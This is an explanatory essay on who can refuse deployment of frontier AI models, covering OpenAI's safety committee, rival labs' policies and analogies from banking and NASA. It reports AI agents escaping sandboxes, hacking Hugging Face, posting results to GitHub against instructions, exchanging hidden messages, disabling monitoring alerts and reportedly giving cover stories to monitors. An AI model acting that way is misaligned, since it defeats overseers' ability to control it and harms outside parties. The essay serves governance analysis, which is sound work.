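# An AI developer's power to refuse deployment: what makes it credible and how outsiders could check its use

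## What it means to refuse deployment

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished AI model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within the tasks it had permission to do and for telling users what it had done (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). What can outsiders infer from this?

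At the least, somebody at OpenAI was able to stop a launch that month, and did. The announcement leaves open who that was, whether any rule obliged them to refuse, whether OpenAI's staff may still use the model, and whether they would have refused if a rival had been about to launch something better. These questions concern the refusal power, the authority to withhold, delay, restrict, suspend or withdraw the deployment of an AI model. Deployment means making a model available for use by the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff and computer systems. The person or body that holds the refusal power over a given deployment is its gatekeeper. When the gatekeeper works for the developer or sits on its board, as at OpenAI, the power is a restraint the company places on itself.

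### From training to public release

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer adjusts the weights over a long computation until the model produces useful text and code. In a later phase called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks by trial and error, and the developer's software rewards it for passing tests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

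The next steps vary by company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the document, a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and OpenAI evaluates both the model and the safeguards around it.

During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what software can reach, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. For the same reason, it trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors what they do. A Japanese press account of the same document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a central switch, the Control Room, that stops research models' output within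 35 seconds of an order.

Internal deployment begins when employees take the model out of the sandbox and use it for practical work, for instance through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can catch it misbehaving, partly by replaying records of past work in Codex, its programming tool. It also installs the classifiers that protect the public versions. These programs detect and block dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack. The model's behaviour in staff use informs the decision on public release, which normally comes after the company has been using the model for a while.

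OpenAI's third stage covers both limited access and public release. Under limited access, the developer chooses its users. OpenAI runs two such programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, which reserve stronger capabilities for specialists it has vetted. A company can also release a model in steps, as OpenAI began doing with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Before a wide release, OpenAI runs further evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools, reviews the alerts from internal use again and publishes its test results in a system card. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

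OpenAI is less specific about who conducts the reviews between stages. It says only that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review its determinations and that a committee of its parent foundation's board may oversee them.

### Five forms of refusal

A gatekeeper can say no at any of these points, and can do so in more than one way.

- To withhold a model is to decide that a given group of users will not get it, as OpenAI decided for GPT-6.1 Astra and the public.
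- To delay is to decide that they will get it later, on some date or once some condition holds. A launch planned for October might move to December while engineers repair a safeguard.
- To restrict is to allow only some users or some uses. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly told staff to stop putting cryptography problems to the company's models, for fear of a breakthrough that would break encryption in use across the internet. The report, relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, has no confirmation from OpenAI.
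- To suspend is to stop, for a time, a use that has already begun. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. Later it let workloads back after assessing them individually, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).
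- To withdraw is to end such a use for good. Had OpenAI never let those workloads back, it would have withdrawn the models from them.

Withholding and delay can be hard to tell apart from outside. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Customers therefore experienced the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 as a delay.

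A pause in training is different from a refusal to deploy, although companies tend to announce the two together. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause slowed model development but did not by itself take any existing model away from anyone. The same executives may well make both kinds of decision, and the same worries may prompt them.

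A developer can undo any of the five kinds of refusal as long as it keeps the weights. It can later release a model it withheld or bring back one it withdrew. Because only destroying every copy of the weights would make a refusal final, a refusal today is weak evidence that the developer will still refuse next year.

Undoing an approval is harder. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict, suspend or withdraw it at any time, but it cannot reverse what users did in the meantime. Some may have copied part of the model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Stopping a model also takes longer than the Control Room's 35 seconds suggest, because they are counted from the order and exclude the time someone needs to decide to give it. On 20 September one of OpenAI's agents (a model that carries out a task on its own) got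 out of its training environment through a badly configured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. By OpenAI's account, as 日本時事新聞 summarises it, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The work stopped after two and a half hours.

A developer cannot recall published weights. Everyone who has downloaded them keeps a working copy, even if the developer takes down the download page or withdraws its own service. OpenAI is among the developers that have released models outsiders can download and run on their own machines. With such a release, the gatekeeper can refuse only before publication, by withholding or delaying it. If someone steals an internal model's weights, the company likewise can no longer control who uses the model.

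### Commitments, powers and checks

Discussions of AI safety policy often run together three arrangements that do different work.

A voluntary commitment is a company's statement of what it will do, and no outside body can enforce it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares the safety policies of several developers. The features it lists include commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the company has measures in place to deal with them. OpenAI sets out its version in its *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 edition sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, regardless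 of any plans for release.

A refusal power determines who may refuse deployment. Under the same framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's committee oversees the decision. A company could publish a strict commitment without giving anyone in particular the authority to act on it, or give someone the power to block deployment without publishing any rules.

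External verification means that people the developer does not control can see what the company did. A company's report on itself does not qualify, however detailed. OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments for the AI summit in Paris described its access controls, penetration tests and rewards for people who report bugs, but readers had only OpenAI's word for all of it. The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) come closer to external verification. They give the assessors access to unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But an assessor with extensive access may still have no say in a launch, and the four agreements cover the models and their safeguards, not how the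 gatekeepers reached their decisions.

The gap between a commitment and a power shows most clearly where the two diverge. A gatekeeper may refuse where no rule requires it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model in use inside the company had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, worked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI took the model down, improved the safeguards and put it back into internal use. No law obliged the company to do any of this, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* observes. The reasons that Jain gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also fall outside the main dangers for which the 2025 framework sets thresholds, namely biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. (OpenAI had tightened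 its alignment requirements after July, so some internal rule may have applied.)

A gatekeeper may also approve a deployment that a rule forbids. Suppose tests put a new model at the High level for cyberattacks, and the Safety Advisory Group recommends holding it until the safeguards improve. OpenAI's leadership considers the existing safeguards good enough, rejects the recommendation and launches. Whether this breaks the commitment depends on what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk, and the people who want to launch interpret that phrase. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had also reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. None of this is evidence that OpenAI has overridden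 its advisers, but it does mean that nobody can predict a launch decision from the published rule.

### The model that stays inside the company

If a developer decides that a model is too dangerous for the public but keeps using it for its own research, has it refused deployment?

A developer can refuse one deployment of a model and approve another. Under this definition, refusal applies to a particular use by particular people, so "the company refused to deploy the model" is incomplete without naming the users. This distinction began to matter in 2026, when people inside the leading companies started arguing for keeping the best models in-house permanently.

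The news site Axios reported that argument on 24 November 2026 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026). The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The sources said that in internal tests the models had become difficult or even impossible to control, and that the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or produced cover stories for the people monitoring them. Some insiders want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. Employees also told Axios they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

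The story draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind, and some have direct knowledge of the models. But it relies on what they told a reporter, not on published measurements, and the number of sources does not show how many of their colleagues disagree. The Russian business outlet Inc. Russia pointed out that the companies do not disclose the characteristics of unreleased models, so outsiders cannot yet judge the scale of the threat. OpenAI's own disclosures support part of the account, since models got past the company's containment in both the July break-in and the September escape. The claim about cover stories, which would matter more for any gatekeeper who relies on monitoring, still lacks public evidence of that quality.

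An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and extends to its own use of its models.

That is right, I think most readers of the incident reports would agree, but it needs a qualification.

Withholding a model from public release removes one large danger, that outsiders will try to misuse it. OpenAI treats the arrival of such users as the main change at public release. Other dangers remain, and Transformer describes several. Researchers often work with variants of a model that lack the public version's guardrails, so a malicious employee, or an intruder with an employee's access, would have a more dangerous tool than any customer. Models now write much of the code that companies use to build their next models, and a model that skewed a few experiments or hid an inconvenient result would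 be hard to catch. A model might also copy its own weights to a server outside the company's control, and then no one could recall it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such accidents to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board.

The main model involved in the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Even a strict gatekeeper with authority only over public releases would therefore have had no occasion to refuse it.

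Authority over internal deployment might not have helped either, because the break-in happened during an evaluation, which OpenAI counts as part of the research stage, before the review for internal deployment. Research at OpenAI can also involve heavy use of a model. The company has set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and gives this as an example of research on a larger scale than ordinary public use. This is already internal deployment by the definition above, but OpenAI treats it as research and relies on the sandbox and the monitors for protection. A refusal power meant to cover internal use therefore has to cover the research stage as well, or the gatekeeper will never review some of the most intensive uses of a model.

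Refusing internal use of a model slows the company's own research, and outsiders may never hear of it, whereas cancelling a launch loses revenue and is visible to customers and rivals. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed the GitHub episode at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after publicly celebrating the same model's mathematics. If companies do keep their strongest models in-house, as some of the Axios sources propose, the most important deployment decisions will be about internal use, which is hardest for outsiders to see.

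Legislators have addressed internal use but require little of developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, in nearly identical wording, require developers to review their protections when they decide to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". Both laws therefore treat extensive internal use as a separate decision from release. Neither sets a minimum standard for the protections, according to Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a group that works on AI legislation.

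Outside research on internal use is also at an early stage. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the November agreements, under which six people from Apollo Research are to work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one of them on internal deployment. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. None of these claims covers whether anyone at OpenAI has ever refused an internal deployment, or on what grounds.

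## Who can stop a release, on paper and in fact

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra could have come from Jain's safety staff, OpenAI's leadership, or the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. An outsider can use the company's rules to find out which of them had the right to stop the launch, but the rules are a much poorer guide to whose judgement settled the matter.

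### Formal and effective authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority from real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, as set out in a charter, contract or policy. Real authority is the ability to change the outcome, and Aghion and Tirole argued that it tends to go to whoever holds the information.

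In their model, a principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent works for her. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than choosing nothing. Each can put effort into finding out, and the principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal finds out, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent finds out, he recommends his favourite, and she accepts because their interests overlap enough to make his choice better for her than none. The agent, who has no right to decide, therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

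Suppose a safety committee manages to form its own view of 20% of launches, while the company's staff understand 95% of them. The committee then decides 20% of launches, the staff decide 76% (0.8 × 0.95), and nobody knows enough to decide the remaining 4%. Giving the committee a stronger legal right would not change these figures, but giving it more time or its own staff would.

The model assumes that an uninformed principal goes along with the recommendation, but a safety gatekeeper need not. If a bad launch could do great harm, knowing too little about it is a reason to refuse. A gatekeeper can act on that reason more easily when a launch needs its approval, because the developer then has to produce enough evidence to get it. If the launch goes ahead unless the gatekeeper objects, the gatekeeper has to find grounds for objecting, usually in material that the developer controls.

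### What the California memorandum gives OpenAI's committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI accepted those conditions in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October. The memorandum is the fullest public statement of the committee's powers.

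Paragraph 8 requires the PBC's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role.

Under paragraph 9, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the PBC. The nonprofit's board gave the committee its authority in a resolution passed on 15 September 2024. That authority includes overseeing safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The two organisations also committed to signing a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions in this area.

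Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

The remaining provisions are about whether the committee can use this power. Its chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives all the information the PBC's directors regularly get and anything else they see on AI safety and security (paragraph 10). The PBC must supply the staff, research and technology the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement over what is reasonable (paragraph 13). Within a year, at least one more director was to sit only on the nonprofit's board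 (paragraph 14).

On paper this is a strong power, but OpenAI has not published two of the documents that define it, the September 2024 resolution and the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, pointed this out in a review of the first eleven months. The company also has not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. These two gaps make it harder to predict a decision about a release.

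It is unclear whether a launch can go ahead if the committee says nothing. An "approval right" suggests that the launch has to wait for the committee's consent. But OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed", which sounds more like a right to object. The memorandum asks for an approval right "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, so the older, weaker description may be the accurate one.

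The other gap is internal deployment. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the only halt the memorandum mentions is a halt to a *release*. The phrase "mitigation measures" is probably broad enough to let the committee order staff to stop using a model, or to stop a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but only someone who has read the contract could be sure.

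The Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring. In September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, it still did not reflect the committee's power to stop a deployment.

### Who decides at the other developers

Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee charged with carrying out the policy, decide whether a model may go ahead after tests show that it may need stronger safeguards. If they approve, they must send their decision and the evidence to Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a growing share of its directors.

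The policy gives neither the board nor the Trust a vote on the launch. The board could still stop one by instructing or replacing the chief executive. The trustees would first have to install directors willing to overrule the executives, and do it before the launch date. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone in his position knows far more about a new model than an outside director does, but he also helped build the company that a refusal would hurt.

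The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's dangerous capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal governance body must find the case adequate. The framework mentions several such councils, all inside Google.

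Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also of February 2025, leaves the choice to senior decision-makers without specifying their posts. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so no one there could sustain a refusal against his wishes. xAI, which Elon Musk controls, planned in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 to give named employees responsibility for particular risks, but described no committee or officer whose consent a launch requires.

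Most of these policies do not cover appointment or dismissal. Where a policy omits either, the table gives the usual arrangement in a company, which is that management or the board decides.

| Developer | Gatekeeper | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Who can overrule | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (memorandum, October 2025) | Safety and Security Committee | Foundation board | Foundation board | Nobody named; the Foundation board could change the committee's authority after notifying the Attorney General | OpenAI's leadership and safety staff |
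| Anthropic (policy, May 2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board; management for the officer | Board; management for the officer | Board | Anthropic's staff, with some outside comment |
| Google DeepMind (framework, February 2025) | Internal councils | Google's management | Google's management | Google's senior executives | Google DeepMind's staff |
| Meta (framework, February 2025) | Senior decision-makers | Management | Management | Zuckerberg | Meta's research and product teams |
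| xAI (framework, August 2025) | None specified | Management | Management | Musk | xAI's staff |

According to these documents, OpenAI is the only one of the five developers that gives people outside management the power to stop a release. Its committee has a legal duty to ignore investors, but depends on the company to learn what the models can do. Anthropic's two gatekeepers work on the models every day and answer to the same investors as the rest of the company. The last column hardly varies, because the developer's own staff prepare the case whoever holds the formal authority.

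### How independent the committee is

The committee became more independent in September 2024, when OpenAI re-formed it without Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI had listed him as a member a month earlier, when Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board. Kolter became chair of the new committee, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

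In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain objected mainly to the overlap between the two boards. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors at the time, all except Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board, so they also owed duties to the company the nonprofit was supposed to oversee. The campaign counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They included the heads of Nubank and BNY, financial firms that buy OpenAI's services, who had joined both boards in July.

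Of the six, only D'Angelo, whose company's Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer, was on the committee in 2024. So the commercial ties are a more serious problem for the Foundation's board, which controls the committee's budget and membership, than for the committee's deliberations.

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee on 9 September 2026, and said he would attend the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. His appointment satisfied paragraph 14 about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published for the agreement's first anniversary, called the appointment the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still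 served on both boards.

The committee looks better than the board on this measure. If its 2024 members all remain, two of the five now have no vote at the company, though the three who do could still outvote them.

Christiano is also an unusual choice for a company that wanted a compliant director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He will presumably ask hard questions, but he still needs two more votes to stop a release.

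The mission-only rule partly makes up for the overlap. A director who wants to refuse a release has a legal answer to anyone who complains about lost revenue. But the mission is broad enough to also support a release, because a director can argue that people benefit from having a useful model sooner. The Foundation's wealth makes that argument more tempting, since its money for grants depends largely on what OpenAI is worth. The Foundation held $167 billion in December 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

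The Foundation will also receive more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that this could bias the committee's decisions towards speed. Read strictly, paragraph 8 forbids directors to weigh the money from these shares as a shareholder's interest, but it less clearly forbids them to consider the diseases the money might help cure.

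### What the committee knows, and who tells it

Under the arrangement OpenAI announced in 2024, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams. Its chair has the right to see whatever the PBC's directors see, but this covers only information that has already reached the company's board.

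In the summer of 2026, much of what OpenAI's staff noticed may not have reached the people who could stop a release. Not For Private Gain assembled a chronology from OpenAI's disclosures. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents meant to be working separately were exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began later that week. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until Hugging Face made the attack public.

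Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. Either it knew and let the evaluation continue, or nobody consulted it and it had no chance to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but that is a different job from deciding whether a test should continue.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began a lawsuit against the PBC and the Foundation in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A committee could not usefully examine every one of those incidents, so somebody at the company has to choose which ones to bring to it. Whoever makes that choice holds a large part of the effective authority to stop a release.

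The evidence can also become unreliable before any human sees it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Even an honest briefing based on those monitors would have misled the committee.

An earlier OpenAI board faced a simpler version of this problem. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023, testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the board had not been confident it was getting the information it needed to make informed decisions. The board had formal authority to oversee the company's products, but *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a press account of the trial, reports that Altman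 did not tell the board in advance about launching ChatGPT.

A second source of evidence would help the committee more than further legal powers would. The four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* could provide it if they reported their findings directly to the committee before a launch. Having its own staff would give the committee another source.

### Staff and time

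Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grant-making and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grant-making organisation, even though the nonprofit's committee can halt any release.

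The committee may have help despite the lack of public evidence. It might borrow analysts from the PBC under paragraph 13, and OpenAI would have no particular reason to announce it. But borrowed analysts return to their old managers afterwards, and a careful analyst will bear that in mind when writing a report that could delay a launch. The nonprofit's board has the last word on resources and could insist on permanent staff, but nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company that would pay for them.

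The committee relies on the company's safety staff, so what happened to the Preparedness team matters here. The team's job was to assess whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

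The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. That may work well for a biological hazard or a cyberattack considered alone. But a committee of outsiders may now find that Jain, an executive, is the only person with an overall view of the risks. Previously, a team whose sole task was catastrophic risk could have briefed the committee.

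The committee's members are part-time. D'Angelo runs a company, Kolter has a university post, and Christiano was still a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when he joined. (According to the Foundation's announcement, he is recusing himself there from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses some of his help with testing models.) Ten days passed between the first advice not to stop the cyber evaluation and the decision to resume it. A committee can meet in that time if someone calls it, but it cannot monitor a training run.

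How long the committee has to review a planned launch depends, again, on what happens if it says nothing. If OpenAI actually needs the committee's approval, the committee can take as long as it likes, and delay hurts the company more than the committee. If the committee has only a right to object, each day it spends reviewing leaves less time before the launch. Kolter testified in May that the committee had formally asked for two delays, so it has sometimes been able to get more time.

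### Who can remove the gatekeeper

The memorandum does not protect committee members' seats. The nonprofit must notify the Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it could replace the members without notifying anyone. The board's choice of chair is somewhat limited, because the chair must be a director who has no seat on the PBC's board. Since September, only Kolter, Christiano or a new director could qualify.

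The PBC's shareholders have no direct power over the committee. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement explains that they can dismiss the PBC's own directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the ordinary equity at the restructuring. If votes follow equity, the other shareholders would need about nine in ten of their own votes to reach two-thirds without the Foundation. That majority would be difficult to assemble, but a director who sits on both boards and has just deprived investors of a launch could not rule it out.

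Formal rules on dismissal may matter less than what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's six-member board then had complete legal control of the company. On 17 November four of its members removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days more than 700 of some 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of the signatories had money at stake, because a pending sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back by 22 November. Three of the four directors who had voted against him, McCauley among them, left the board. The fourth, D'Angelo, stayed and is the only one of the four to have served on the committee since.

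Hardly anyone disputed the board's right to fire Sam Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the firing for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion. But the employees and Microsoft could make the company worthless if the decision stood, and the directors had no way to prevent that.

This episode is weaker evidence about a refused launch than critics of OpenAI sometimes suggest. WilmerHale found that the dismissal arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. Delaying a model is also a far smaller demand on employees than replacing a popular chief executive a few weeks before they can sell their shares. Staff worried about safety might even welcome a refusal.

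But the episode is relevant to what the committee could do if management ignored or misled it. Its last resort would be to ask the Foundation's board to remove the executives responsible. Everyone involved remembers the previous attempt, and Altman sits on the board that would have to make the next one. The committee is most secure when management is already inclined to accept its decisions, and it makes the least difference in those cases.

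### Evidence from banks and the space shuttle

AI developers have not had gatekeepers long enough to show whether strong ones reduce harm, but banks have had them longer. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 large American bank holding companies, using data from 1995 to 2010.

Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. It included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. Tail risk here means how far a bank's shares fell on its worst trading days of the year. Over the whole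 period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

The index mostly measures effective authority. A bank could give its risk officer every formal right and still score poorly by paying the officer little and convening the committee rarely. The pattern therefore supports the view that a gatekeeper's status and working time matter as well as its rights. It does not establish that strong risk officers *caused* the better results, because cautious banks may both hire strong officers and avoid bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the two explanations statistically, but risk officers were not assigned to banks at random. Banks can also learn from decades of loan losses, whereas an AI gatekeeper has to judge dangers that may never have occurred.

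NASA is the closer parallel, because its managers also had to approve launches of complicated machines on a schedule. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

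That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that engineers had been required to prove that the shuttle was *unsafe*, when the normal rule required proof that it was safe. Schedule pressure had reversed the default without anyone rewriting the rule. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would control technical standards and every waiver from them and have no responsibility for schedules or costs. OpenAI's committee meets the last condition on paper, through the mission-only rule, but has nothing that resembles a separate budget.

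NASA gave the role to its chief engineer in 2005. In June 2006, managers met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery could fly while parts of its fuel tank might still shed dangerous foam. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait for rescue aboard the International Space Station. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, for much the same reason. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

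The flight landed safely, but its outcome could not show whether Griffin's decision was right or reckless. Unlike before Columbia, the objection reached the person who made the decision, and he had to answer it. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their dissent on the flight's certificate of readiness, so people outside NASA could find out who had objected and who had decided to launch despite the objections.

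## Why a promise to refuse may not be believed

A gatekeeper with good information, its own staff and job security could still approve a launch that the company had promised to refuse. NASA administrator Michael Griffin heard the objections to flying the space shuttle Discovery and launched anyway. An AI developer can expect to face a similar choice, often with a rival's product already on sale, and people who hear its promise today have to guess whether it will still want to refuse then.

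### The commitment problem

It is hard to commit now to an act that will be against one's interest when the time comes. Economists call this the commitment problem. Thomas Schelling illustrated it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who loses his nerve. The kidnapper would like to let his victim go but fears that the victim will then identify him to the police. The victim gladly promises silence, but the promise is worthless because he will have no reason to keep it once he is free. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess a crime of his own to the kidnapper, or commit one in front of him, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. The victim would then have a reason to stay silent after his release.

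Schelling made a similar point about companies. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, and it benefits the company by making its promises believable. Nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they could not take it to court. A voluntary commitment on AI safety mostly lacks this legal backing, because the people a launch might harm usually have no contract to enforce.

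Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the problem arises even for an honest planner whose aims never change. Suppose a government wants no one to build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will never pay for dams there. This is the best policy before anyone builds, but once there are houses, the best choice is to protect them, so the government will build the dams. People foresee this and build. Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change. For example, new economic rules passed by Congress could take effect only after two years.

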